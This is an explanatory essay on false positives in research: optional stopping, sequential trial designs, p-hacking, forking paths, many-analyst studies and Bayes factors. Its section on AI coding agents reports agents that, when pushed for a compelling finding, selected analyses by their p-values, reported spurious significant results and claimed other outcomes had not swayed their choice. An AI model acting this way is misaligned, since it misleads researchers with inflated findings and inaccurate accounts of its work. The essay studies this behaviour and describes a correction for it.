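If a drug does nothing, two independent tests at the 5% level have a 9.75% chance of producing at least one false positive. The actual rate is lower because half of the patients in the second test were also in the first. However, this overlap makes a false positive in the second test more likely when the first result just missed the threshold. If the first test gives p = 0.08, the second has a 15% chance of being significant.

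In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out how quickly the risk of a false positive grows with more tests. The table gives the false-positive rates for equally spaced looks, where each look is a test of all the data collected so far. The right-hand column gives the threshold needed at every look to keep the overall rate at 5%.

| Number of looks | False-positive rate with a threshold of 0.05 at each look | Threshold at each look for a total rate of 5% |
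|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.0294 |
| 3 | 10.7% | 0.0221 |
| 5 | 14.2% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |

Lakens's *Sequential Analysis* gives further false-positive rates from the 1969 work, 37.4% after 100 looks and 53% after 1,000. The rate rises more and more slowly, but with unlimited participants it would reach 100%. When a drug has no effect, its p-value moves up and down as data come in and will eventually fall below 0.05. In a simulated example from Lakens's *Error control*, it did so at 83 people per group and then rose again. A researcher who stopped at 83 would have published a significant result that would have disappeared with a few more participants.

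The false-positive rate also depends on when testing begins. Simmons and colleagues simulated a researcher who tests after every additional person per group, up to 50 per group. The rate was 22.1% when testing began at 10 people per group and 16.3% when it began at 20. Testing only after every 20 additional people per group reduced these rates to 12.7% and 10.4%.

A study's false-positive rate depends on its whole plan, including what the researchers would have done if the data had come out differently. Suppose a hospital runs one test, gets p = 0.03 and stops. If it would have recruited more patients and tested again after a nonsignificant result, its procedure still has a false-positive rate above 5%.

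### Sequential designs

Researchers can have good reasons to look at data early. For example, if one treatment in a trial is clearly better, doctors should stop giving patients the worse one. **Sequential designs** allow for this by using a stricter threshold at each look. The thresholds in the table come from Stuart Pocock's 1977 method. In a simulation with three looks, *Data peeking without p hacking* (Lakens, 2014) found that Pocock's threshold of 0.0221 gave a total false-positive rate of 4.95%. A Bonferroni correction would also work, but it is stricter than necessary because the tests share data. For two looks, it requires 0.025 instead of Pocock's 0.0294.

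Looking at the data more often during a trial increases the largest sample it may need. In an example from *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a trial with 90% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation needs 168 patients with a single test and up to 220 with ten looks. When the treatment works, however, many trials stop early, so a sequential design usually needs fewer patients on average.

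Under Pocock's method, a trial with five looks could finish with p = 0.03 and not be significant, which many doctors find hard to accept. The O'Brien–Fleming method mostly avoids this problem by using thresholds that start extremely strict and relax later. For five looks, they are 0.000005, 0.0013, 0.0085, 0.0228 and 0.0417. With **alpha spending**, a more flexible method, researchers decide in advance how much of the 5% false-positive risk they may use up by each stage of the trial. They can then change the number and timing of the looks, as long as the results do not influence those changes.

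Sequential designs are now routine in medicine. The trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, for example, planned five analyses with a stricter threshold for each. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with explaining the problem to doctors in a two-page note with two simple tables. US and European regulators endorsed sequential designs in 1998.

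A sequential design controls false positives but does not remove the winner's curse. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* describes simulated trials of a treatment with a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations. The average estimated effect was 0.53 in the trials that reached significance, most of which did so before the final look.

### How many published findings are false

The 61% in the 2011 simulations is the probability that a study of a nonexistent effect comes out significant if the researcher uses all four choices. The share of published findings that are false also depends on how many of the tested effects are real. Suppose every researcher p-hacked this heavily and every study of a real effect came out significant. Then 38% of significant findings would be false if half of the tested effects were real, and 6% if nine in ten were.

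In *False False Positive Psychology*, a 2021 post on the blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues that such heavy p-hacking is the exception. Schimmack points out that each choice on its own adds little to the false-positive rate, and considers using all four in every study massive p-hacking that is hard to distinguish from fraud. Even then, a researcher would get two false positives in a row only 36% of the time. Schimmack therefore suspects that the researchers who ran the song experiments were lucky, p-hacked even harder than in their simulations, or left failed experiments unreported.

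Schimmack simulated the Beatles experiment with three groups, two outcomes, ten possible adjustments and repeated testing up to about 200 people per group. This produced a false positive 77% of the time, but only about 40% of the time at the first test. The 2011 paper also simulated optional stopping, both as one of the four choices and in a separate set of simulations, although Schimmack says it did not.

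Only 6% of the significant results in Schimmack's simulation had p-values below 0.01, compared with the 20% expected without p-hacking. Schimmack suggests that readers of psychology journals ignore results with p-values above 0.01. This advice is useful for papers whose authors were aiming for 0.05, but if journals adopted 0.01 as their threshold, researchers could aim for that instead. According to the 2011 simulations, they would reach it 21.5% of the time with no real effect.

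Schimmack also estimated the share of false findings in social psychology with z-curve, a statistical method that he helped to develop. It uses the distribution of significant p-values to estimate the discovery rate D, which is the proportion of all tests, published or not, that were significant. The share of significant results that are false can then be at most

0.05 × (1 − D) / (0.95 × D).

In the worst case, every test of a real effect succeeds, so all the non-significant results come from true null hypotheses. Those results make up 95% of the tests of true null hypotheses, and the other 5% are false positives. In a representative sample of social psychology results, the share of tests that were significant (D) was 23%, so at most 18% of the significant results were false positives.

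The 95% confidence interval for this figure extends to 70%. A larger set of 2,208 p-values, from highly cited articles by eminent social psychologists, gave a maximum of 15%, with an interval that extends to 47%. For the ten researchers with the lowest discovery rates, the figure was 76%, although selecting the most extreme cases exaggerates the contrast. These estimates are evidence against the claim that most findings in the field are false, but Schimmack accepts that up to half could be.

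Schimmack also thinks counting false positives is the wrong aim. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is real, but a study with 40 people has only a 6% chance of detecting it, compared with a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no effect. A significant result from such a study is therefore almost no evidence of whether the effect exists. P-hacking can also do harm without adding false positives, by greatly exaggerating a small real effect.

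Nelson and colleagues argue that p-hacking, more than unpublished studies, explains how psychologists got so many significant results from low-powered studies. To get four false positives in the predicted direction, researchers who don't p-hack would need to run about 160 studies, but those whose p-hacking raises their false-positive rate to 61% would need only 13. Schimmack replies that the literature is equally biased whether one researcher tests 20 outcomes or 20 researchers test one each. Nine of the 13 studies would still be unsuccessful, which partly supports Schimmack.

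Nelson and colleagues say that nobody knows how many published findings are false, and that researchers should adopt methods that prevent p-hacking whatever the number is.

### The authors' retrospect

In *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) looked back on their earlier paper. They recalled that around 2010 they had stopped believing many published findings, though they did not suspect fraud. They knew many researchers, themselves included, who had dropped measures, groups or participants to get a significant result. Everyone thought this was wrong the way jaywalking is wrong, but the simulations convinced the three of them it was more like robbing a bank.

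They were disappointed by how other researchers had used their advice. In three leading psychology journals, they found 23 articles reporting new experiments that cited their disclosure rules. Only four cited the rules to say that the researchers had disclosed all their measures, groups and exclusions and how they had chosen their sample size. Articles most often cited the minimum of 20 people per group, which the three now regretted. Groups of 20 are too small even to show reliably that men are heavier than women. They suggested treating any study with fewer than 50 people per group as underpowered unless there was evidence otherwise.

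They had also come to think that disclosure was not enough, and recommended **preregistration**, in which researchers record their measures and analyses in a time-stamped document before they collect any data. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can see which analyses they planned in advance. If the Beatles experiment had been preregistered, a sceptic could have checked whether the adjustment for father's age was in the plan.

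## Flexible analysis without a deliberate search

A researcher can run one test, report it honestly and still have a false-positive rate well above 5%. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, attribute this to analysis choices that depend on the data. As with optional stopping, the p-value depends on what the researcher would have done with every dataset the study could have produced. The usual calculation assumes the same test each time. If different data would have led the researcher to a different test, which might also have been significant, the calculation misses some of the ways to get a false positive, even if the researcher ran only one test on the actual data.

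Suppose the hospital tries a useless painkiller on equal numbers of men and women. The staff plot the results, see which sex shows the larger difference between drug and placebo, and test only that sex. The result is significant whenever the smaller of the two possible p-values is below 0.05. With two independent tests, this happens 9.75% of the time. The false-positive rate would be the same if the staff tested both sexes and reported the better result.

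Gelman and Loken use symbols to distinguish these procedures. Let y be the data, T the test statistic and φ the set of analysis choices, such as which people to exclude and which groups to compare. Researchers who fix φ before they see the data compute T(y; φ). Researchers who fish for significance compute T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and report the best result. Researchers on a forking path compute only T(y; φ(y)), a single test whose details depend on the data. Researchers accused of multiple comparisons usually reply that they did not fish, which implies that they fixed φ in advance. Gelman and Loken think that most neither fished nor fixed φ in advance. They also regret having used the word "fishing", because researchers who know they ran only one analysis conclude that the criticism does not apply to them.

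A choice that depends on the data raises the false-positive rate only if it is related to the result. If a hospital comparing two groups of patients drops a question because most patients in both groups left it blank, the p-values for the other questions can still be valid. Gelman and Loken show that the data in the studies they criticize could have been analyzed in many ways, but do not measure how much the researchers' choices depended on the results.

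### A study of red and pink clothing

One of their examples is a 2013 paper by the psychologists Alec Beall and Jessica Tracy. It reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink than women at other points in their menstrual cycles. The data came from 100 volunteers on the internet and 24 college students.

Beall and Tracy combined red and pink, but a difference in only one of the colours would also have fitted their theory. They compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days. Another team, publishing a similar study in the same journal that year, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the rest. Beall and Tracy found the pattern in both of their samples, but if it had appeared in only one, they could have attributed that to the difference in age between the samples. Three definitions of colour, two sets of comparison days and three ways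 of using the samples already give 18 possible analyses. Beall and Tracy also had choices about whom to include, and nine of the 24 students stayed in the analysis although they did not meet the study's own rule about days since menstruation.

Beall and Tracy replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis drawn from earlier research. Gelman and Loken accept this, but object that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones, and that Beall and Tracy may have chosen one only after seeing the data.

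Agreement among analysts does not make a p-value valid, though a defender may well be right that any sensible analyst with the same data would have made the same choices. The hospital staff who tested whichever sex responded more were following a simple rule that any number of analysts could have agreed on. Their false-positive rate was still 9.75%, because the same rule would have led them to test the other sex if the data had been different.

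The p-value is valid if the researchers would have run the same analysis whatever the data looked like. Gelman and Loken find this implausible because researchers with a fixed plan could have preregistered it, teams working on the same topic make different choices, and the stated hypotheses are usually much vaguer than the tests. The first reason is weak, since a researcher can have a plan without publishing it. The second shows that other choices were acceptable in the field, but not that Beall and Tracy would have switched to them. Nobody can tell from a paper what the research team would have done with different data.

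A researcher could also concede the point and say that a paper should report what the data showed, expected or not. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, and say their own most important hypotheses often came from looking at data. But the researcher can then no longer say that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, and needs another way to judge the evidence. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students guessed the future position of erotic images correctly 53.1% of the time (p = 0.01). If we assumed beforehand that every true success rate was equally likely, the probability that the students could do better than chance would be over 99%. But that assumption is far too generous, because earlier attempts to demonstrate such abilities had mostly failed.

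Forking paths matter most when effects are small and measurements noisy, because chance can then easily produce a pattern that seems worth following. *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), the version of the essay published in American Scientist, gives the example of a study by Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl, which found that political extremists were more likely to see shades of grey as black or white. The result was significant and fitted an existing theory. Before publishing, the researchers repeated the study with a fixed plan and a large new sample, which they estimated had a 99% chance of detecting the effect, and got p = 0.59. They based that estimate on the effect size from the first study, so the winner's curse had probably inflated it.

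### Many analysts, one dataset

Researchers can't observe how a team would have analysed its data if the data had come out differently, but they can have several teams analyse the same data. Until recently, few such studies reported comparable results. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, a review of the social sciences, found only three that reported every analyst's effect size in the same units, and they covered five hypotheses in total.

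A much larger study, *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026), randomly sampled 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018 and picked one claim from each. At least five researchers independently reanalysed the original data for every claim. Of these reanalyses, 34% gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% gave one within 0.2. In 74% of reanalyses, the researcher reached the same conclusion as the original paper. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction.

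The 34% figure is less serious than it sounds, because 0.05 standard deviations is a narrow margin. In the painkiller trial, it would be half a point of pain relief, while the standard error with 50 patients per group is 2 points. Many of the differences between analysts could therefore be small compared with the uncertainty in the original studies. The 26% of reanalyses that did not support the original conclusion are more serious. Even when all five reanalyses agree, the original result could still be a fluke, because they all used the same data.

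*Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*, a Max Planck Institute note about one participant, reports that all the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for about a third of the studies. If disagreement were equally likely in every study, five analysts would all agree only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵), so the disagreements were probably concentrated in certain studies. The note also reports that observational studies were less robust than experiments, and that experienced researchers were just as likely as others to get divergent results, which suggests that lack of skill was not the main cause.

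Disagreement among analysts shows how much a researcher could gain by p-hacking, but not that anyone did it. P-hacking requires choosing a method by its result. Ten analysts who each have a favourite method they would apply to any dataset may get ten different answers, yet each still has a false-positive rate of 5%. Some of the disagreement may also come from avoidable problems. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, identify three pitfalls that contributed to the variation in earlier studies.

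In the best-known study of this kind, 73 teams used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, as Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. George Borjas and Nate Breznau later reanalysed the study and found that researchers who favoured tougher immigration policies tended to report more harmful effects. This is closer to evidence of bias, but it is still ambiguous because researchers' politics may have influenced which methods they preferred before they saw any results, or which results they kept.

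### AI agents as analysts

The same immigration question has since been used to test AI coding agents, which are language models that can read files and write and run code. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, said they regularly used such agents. Unlike a human team, an agent can start again with no memory of its earlier work and analyse different data. Researchers can therefore observe whether its choice of analysis changes with the data, which Gelman and Loken could only argue about.

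Gunsilius and colleagues first simulated trials of an imaginary employment programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, including employment, debt and health, measured after 6 and 12 months. The researchers told the agent to explore the data and to give a team one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. The agent could choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression.

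Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. Testing all 18 outcome measures once would give at least one false positive 60% of the time if they were independent, and less often if they were correlated. The three highest rates are above 60%, which suggests that those three agents also searched through subgroups or alternative regressions.

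These agents were under pressure to find something, so the figures are not error rates for ordinary requests. They often ran hundreds of tests, so much of what they did was closer to fishing than to a forking path. Many disclosed this. Three of the four agents corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple comparisons somewhere in their reports, but none gave the corrected p-value as its headline result.

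A more basic problem with the agents' corrections was that the number of tests they counted depended on the data. In a separate analysis of real data on the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and used Holm's method to raise its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues reran the agent on 200 versions of the data with the treatment shuffled, its count varied from 12 to 1,252. No count included the analyses the agent would have run on different data, so a correction based on such a count has no guaranteed error rate.

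### The replay correction

Gunsilius and colleagues propose to correct the p-value by measuring how strongly the agent's choice depends on the result. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports one analysis, its p-value u and the code.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data, without replacement, and run the same code on each. They sort the subsamples into those with a p-value of u or less and those with a higher one.
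3. They restart the agent on subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt, and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. Let a₁ be this proportion in the group with low p-values and a₀ the proportion in the other group.
4. They calculate the corrected p-value, u·a₁ / [u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀].

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If there is no effect, the p-value for a fixed analysis is at or below u with probability u. The numerator is the probability that the p-value is that low and the agent chooses the analysis, and the denominator is the total probability that the agent chooses it. Their ratio is the probability of such a low p-value among the datasets for which the agent would have reported this analysis. If the agent is equally likely to choose it in both groups, a₁ = a₀ and the p-value does not change.

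The hospital that tested only one sex shows how this works. Suppose it tested women and got p = 0.05. Under its rule, it would choose women 97.5% of the time when their p-value is 0.05 or less, and 47.5% of the time when it is higher. The corrected p-value is

0.05 × 0.975 / (0.05 × 0.975 + 0.95 × 0.475) = 0.0975,

which is exactly the false-positive rate calculated earlier. The correction needs no list of the other tests the hospital might have run.

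In one application, Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna the immigration survey and asked for the most compelling finding for a pro-immigration think tank. It tried six outcomes and picked support for helping the unemployed because that had "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.0123). It said it had looked at the other outcomes to check breadth and that they had not influenced its decision. In the replays, it chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 subsamples with low p-values and 32 of 500 with higher ones. The result remained significant after correction for this selection (p = 0.0299).

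The minimum-wage data came from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of fast-food restaurants. GPT-6-Luna found that a higher minimum wage increased employment (p = 0.025), and the correction raised the p-value to 0.043. The upper 95% bound on the corrected p-value, which allows for the limited number of replays, was 0.052, so the result failed the stricter test. The agent was at least twice as likely to choose a given way of measuring employment when that measure produced the most significant result. AI reviewers judged over 98% of the replayed analyses to be methodologically sound. Gelman and Loken described this situation, in which each analysis is reasonable but the choice among them depends on the data. However, the prompt had asked for the most statistically compelling finding, so the experiment does not show that agents choose analyses this way unprompted.

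Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no such selection on the same data. It declined to lead with the strongest result because "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the ...". But the same model reported significant results in 74% of the simulated trials with no effect, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of good behaviour on another.

The table shows how well the correction worked for GPT-6-Luna. For the real studies, the researchers shuffled the treatment or invented one, so any effect found would be false.

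| Data | Datasets | Significant by the agent's p-value | Significant after correction | Significant with one test planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
| Three real studies, no effect | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 percentage points | 99 | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 percentage points | 99 | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

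The correction brings the false positive rate close to 5%, but it misses many real effects that a planned test would detect. It also takes hundreds of replays for each result.

The method assumes that the agent runs its analysis correctly, describes it truthfully and recognizes when two analyses are the same, which is the paper's "trust your agent" condition. The chosen test must be valid when planned in advance, and the data must consist of independent units, such as people or whole countries, which rules out most time series. The prompt must not depend on the data, because if a researcher reads the first result and asks the agent to try again, the replays do not capture the researcher's own choices.

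The method also assumes that the agent has a reasonable chance of choosing the same analysis again, which is doubtful when the request is vague. In the simulated trials with no effect, 19 of the 99 original analyses never reappeared in the replays, and the method treated their corrected p-values as 1. A further assumption is that the agent is about as selective on the subsamples as on the full data. This is harder to guarantee, because a pattern that influences the agent's choice in 2,000 records may be invisible in 200. Running more replays would not fix this mismatch.

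### Beliefs and instructions in the prompt

An agent may also favour a conclusion because of a belief. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. For each belief, 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 each fitted 100 models in ten rounds and chose one to report.

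On the immigration question, agents with pro-immigration beliefs tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, and those with anti-immigration beliefs tended to report the opposite. The average gap between them was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with the same views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Even so, 86% of all the reports passed a methodological review by another AI. Human experts also reviewed a sample of 40 reports, and in 78% of these, most of the reviewers found no major error.

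The logs show that the anti-immigration and pro-immigration agents got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. One anti-immigration agent took a negative association as evidence for its view. A pro-immigration agent with almost the same estimate attributed it to differences between countries and added further adjustments. Either response would look reasonable in a published paper.

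Miao and colleagues also propose an "m-value", which measures how extreme a result is among the analyses that could reasonably have been run on the same data. A p-value is instead calculated by holding the analysis fixed and considering how the data could have differed. They estimate the m-value from the thousands of models their agents tried. Among the significant results from the human teams that studied immigration, 40% were in the most extreme 5% of this distribution, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. This is consistent with selective reporting by the teams. However, the m-value depends on which agents and beliefs were used to generate the comparison analyses, and a result can be typical of the analyses tried and still be due to chance.

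The effect of beliefs may not hold for newer models. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced it with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief. GPT-6-Luna was still susceptible to another kind of pressure, since it was the model that found something significant in 98% of the trials with no effect.

Alizadeh and colleagues compared the effect of giving AI agents a belief with that of telling them to select results that support it. They ran Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, using GPT 5.5, 20 times each on the immigration question. Telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy barely changed their average estimates. Another prompt told them to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted that hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's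 estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance, but the number of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex, that number rose from 3 to 5.

Selection could still have occurred even though the estimates were stable. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models in a run, whereas Miao and colleagues looked at the one model each agent chose to report. Claude Code fitted about 53 models per run under the ordinary prompt, so it could emphasize different results and reach a different conclusion without changing the average much.

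Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in Claude Code's verdicts mainly to missing decision rules. Under the ordinary prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. Under the instruction to find support, only eight of 20 did. This seems to be only part of the explanation, because 18 of the runs under that instruction declared support and 12 had no rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have declared support.

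## What a result just under the threshold is worth

Some researchers use "marginally significant" for p-values between 0.05 and 0.10, which miss the usual threshold, and others use it for p-values just under 0.05, which pass and can support a claim of discovery. The evidence barely changes at the threshold. In a study with 80% power, a p-value between 0.05 and 0.06 is 2.1 times as likely when the effect is real as when there is none, and a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 is 2.7 times as likely. Both ratios are low, so a result that just passes is weak evidence even if the researchers planned a single test and ran it honestly.

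### How often a significant result is real

Suppose hospitals test 1,000 painkillers in one trial each, with 80% power, and only 10% of the drugs work. The trials will produce significant results for 80 of the 100 working drugs and 45 of the 900 useless ones, so a drug with a significant result has a 64% chance of working. Colquhoun (2014) works through the same numbers in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*.

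The 64% is an average over strong and weak results. Sorting the trials by p-value gives the following.

| P-value | Working drugs | Useless drugs | Share that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 58.9 | 9 | 87% |
| 0.01 to 0.04 | 18.3 | 27 | 40% |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 2.7 | 9 | 23% |
| All below 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 64% |

A drug whose trial gave a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 probably does not work. Colquhoun reached a similar conclusion by simulating 100,000 trials with a real effect and 100,000 without one. If 10% of tested effects were real, 76% of results with p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 would be false positives.

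Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, called the assumption that only 10% of tested effects are real "wholly unrealistic". Colquhoun (2015), in *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)*, answered that at least 26% of results with p = 0.047 would be false under reasonable assumptions. That figure does not depend on the disputed 10%, because half of the tested effects in his simulations were real. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, calculated that a researcher would need to be 87% sure of an effect before the experiment to have only a 5% risk of a false positive at p = 0.05.

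Statisticians disagree about whether a reader should use the exact p-value. On one traditional view, a test only has to keep the false positive rate at α, and how far a result falls below the threshold doesn't matter. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, call it "simply an egregious mistake" to replace "p = 0.049" with "p < 0.05", because the two statements carry very different information. The 64% is the right figure for a regulator that approves every drug with a significant trial and wants to know how many of them work. Someone reading about one drug with p = 0.049 also knows the exact p-value, and should use the lower figure.

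### The most that p = 0.05 can show

A **Bayes factor** is the number of times more likely the data are if there is a real effect than if there is none. The odds of a real effect after a study are the odds before it multiplied by the Bayes factor. In the example, the odds that a drug works start at 1 to 9. If we know only that the result is significant, the Bayes factor is the power divided by α, which is 0.80/0.05, or 16. If we know that the p-value is between 0.04 and 0.05, the Bayes factor is only 2.7.

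In *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) recommend that researchers report the ratio of power to the significance threshold when they plan a study, and the Bayes factor when they publish the results. They stress that power still matters after a significant result. At 25% power and a threshold of 0.05, the ratio is only 5.

The Bayes factor depends on the assumed size of the real effect, but it has an upper limit. A p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 is most likely when the true effect is about two standard errors. Even then, it occurs only 3.7% of the time, compared with 1% when there is no effect, so the evidence for an effect can't be stronger than 3.7 to 1. The Bayes factor reaches that limit only if the assumed effect happens to match the observed one.

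Sellke and colleagues propose a lower limit for more realistic assumptions:

Bayes factor ≤ 1/(−e · p · ln p).

When an effect is real, p-values cluster near 0. A simple model of this is the density ξp^(ξ−1), where ξ is between 0 and 1 and smaller values mean tighter clustering. Without an effect the density is 1 everywhere, so dividing by it leaves ξp^(ξ−1) as the Bayes factor. Its logarithm, ln ξ + (ξ − 1) ln p, is largest when 1/ξ + ln p = 0, or ξ = −1/ln p. Substituting this value gives the limit above, which applies to p-values below 1/e, or about 0.37.

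The limit is about 2.5 to 1 at p = 0.05, 8 to 1 at 0.01, 14 to 1 at 0.005 and 53 to 1 at 0.001. If a real effect and no effect were equally likely beforehand, the chance of no effect would still be at least 29% after a result with p = 0.05. Sellke and colleagues found almost the same limits by a different method, assuming only that effects are spread symmetrically around zero and that small effects are more likely than large ones.

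These calculations assume the true effect could plausibly be zero or very close to it. Bayarri and colleagues contrast two cancer trials. One adds steroids to standard chemotherapy, and the steroids may well do nothing. The other compares chemotherapy with a new radiation therapy. These two treatments are unlikely to be exactly equal, so the question is which is better. A p-value near 0.05 is much less misleading in that case. If all differences in either direction seemed equally likely beforehand, p = 0.05 leaves only about a 2.5% chance that the treatment with the better results is really the worse one.

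### Large studies

In a very large study, a p-value just under 0.05 can be evidence for the null hypothesis. With 410 patients per group, the painkiller trial has 99% power to detect a true benefit of 3 points. A drug with that benefit would nearly always give a much smaller p-value. It would give a p-value between 0.04 and 0.05 only 0.3% of the time, compared with 1% for a drug with no benefit. Lakens (2015) calculates in a blog post that p-values in this range start to favour the null hypothesis when power exceeds about 96%.

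Huhn (2025), in *I don't think Lindley's paradox supports p-circling*, objects that this argument assumes one particular effect, a benefit of 3 points. The trial with 410 patients per group would have found a benefit of about 1.4 points. That is far from 3 points, but a true benefit of 1.4 points would explain it better than no benefit would. A reader who dismisses the result has ruled out only a 3-point benefit.

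One answer to Huhn is to average over many possible effects. Suppose that real effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and that the estimate has standard error s and is z standard errors from zero. Dividing the probability density of the estimate with an effect by its density without one gives

Bayes factor = exp[(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + s²)] / √(1 + τ²/s²).

With τ = 3 points and z = 2 (p = 0.046), the Bayes factor is 2.2 for 50 patients per group, 1.5 for 410 and 0.5 for 5,000. Huhn is therefore right about the trial with 410 per group, which slightly favours an effect. The trial with 5,000 per group has a significant result but favours the null hypothesis by 2 to 1, a conflict statisticians call **Lindley's paradox**. It arises because p = 0.046 in such a large trial corresponds to an estimate of only 0.4 points, which is close to zero compared with most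 of the effects that seemed possible.

### Repeating a study that just passed

Suppose a trial gets p = 0.05, exactly at the significance threshold, and its estimate is correct. If another hospital repeats the trial with the same number of patients, its estimate is equally likely to be above or below the first one, so the second trial has only a 50% chance of being significant. The chance would be 80% if the first trial had p = 0.005, and 91% if it had p = 0.001. To have an 80% chance of confirming the p = 0.05 result, the second hospital would need twice as many patients.

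The true effect is usually smaller than a significant estimate, which makes the prospects worse. Testing for significance filters out low estimates, much as picking the best of several results does. If the painkiller truly adds 3 points, a trial with 50 patients per group needs to see at least 3.92 points to get a significant result. Every such trial that finds a significant benefit therefore exaggerates it. For a true effect θ and standard error s, the average significant estimate is approximately

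θ + s × φ(1.96 − θ/s) / Φ(θ/s − 1.96),

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and the formula ignores the few significant results in the wrong direction. This gives 5.2 points with 50 patients per group and 3.3 points with 200. Colquhoun's simulations show the same pattern. Significant results exaggerated the true effect by a factor of 1.14 at 78% power, 1.4 at 46% and 1.8 at 22%.

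If the true effect is half the size of an estimate that had p = 0.05, an exact repetition of the trial has only a 16% chance of confirming the effect. Raising that chance to 80% takes about eight times as many patients. When the true effect is very weak, a significant result can even point in the wrong direction. If a painkiller truly adds only half a point of pain relief, nearly one in four significant results from trials with 50 patients per group will show it reducing relief.

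### Ioannidis's argument

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended this reasoning to whole fields. Let R be the ratio of real effects to null effects among those a field tests, and let 1 − β be the power. The share of significant findings that are true is then

(1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α].

In the painkiller example, R is 1/9 and the formula gives 64%. The share falls when studies are small, effects are weak or researchers test many unlikely ideas.

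Ioannidis also allowed for bias, u, which is the proportion of analyses that should have found nothing but that researchers report as findings anyway. If u is 20%, the painkiller trials produce 171 more false findings from the 855 useless drugs with non-significant results, and four more true findings from the 20 working drugs that the trials missed. Only 84 of the 300 reported findings, or 28%, would then be true. Ioannidis concluded that a research claim is more likely to be false than true in most study designs and settings.

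In a comment also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but found the proof partly circular. They argued that the model weakens the evidence from every study so much that none can count more than modestly against the null hypothesis. In the painkiller example, for example, with u fixed at 20%, even perfect trials of unlimited size would produce 100 true findings and 180 false ones, so 64% of findings would still be false.

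Ioannidis (2007) replied that the probability that a finding was true ranged from 0.1% to 85% in the original examples, depending on the design, and that it is probably below 50% for most small or non-randomized studies, even without bias. Ioannidis added that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05.

Ioannidis's formula correctly shows what makes findings unreliable, but his claim that most published findings are false depends on the values he put into it, which are hard to measure. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* describes how Leah Jager and Jeffrey Leek collected 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of medical journals and estimated that 14% of the significant results were false positives. Their method had several limitations, and authors choose which results to put in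 an abstract, but 14% is far below half. Ioannidis's model also treats every effect as either real or absent, and *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics have called its assumptions too pessimistic.

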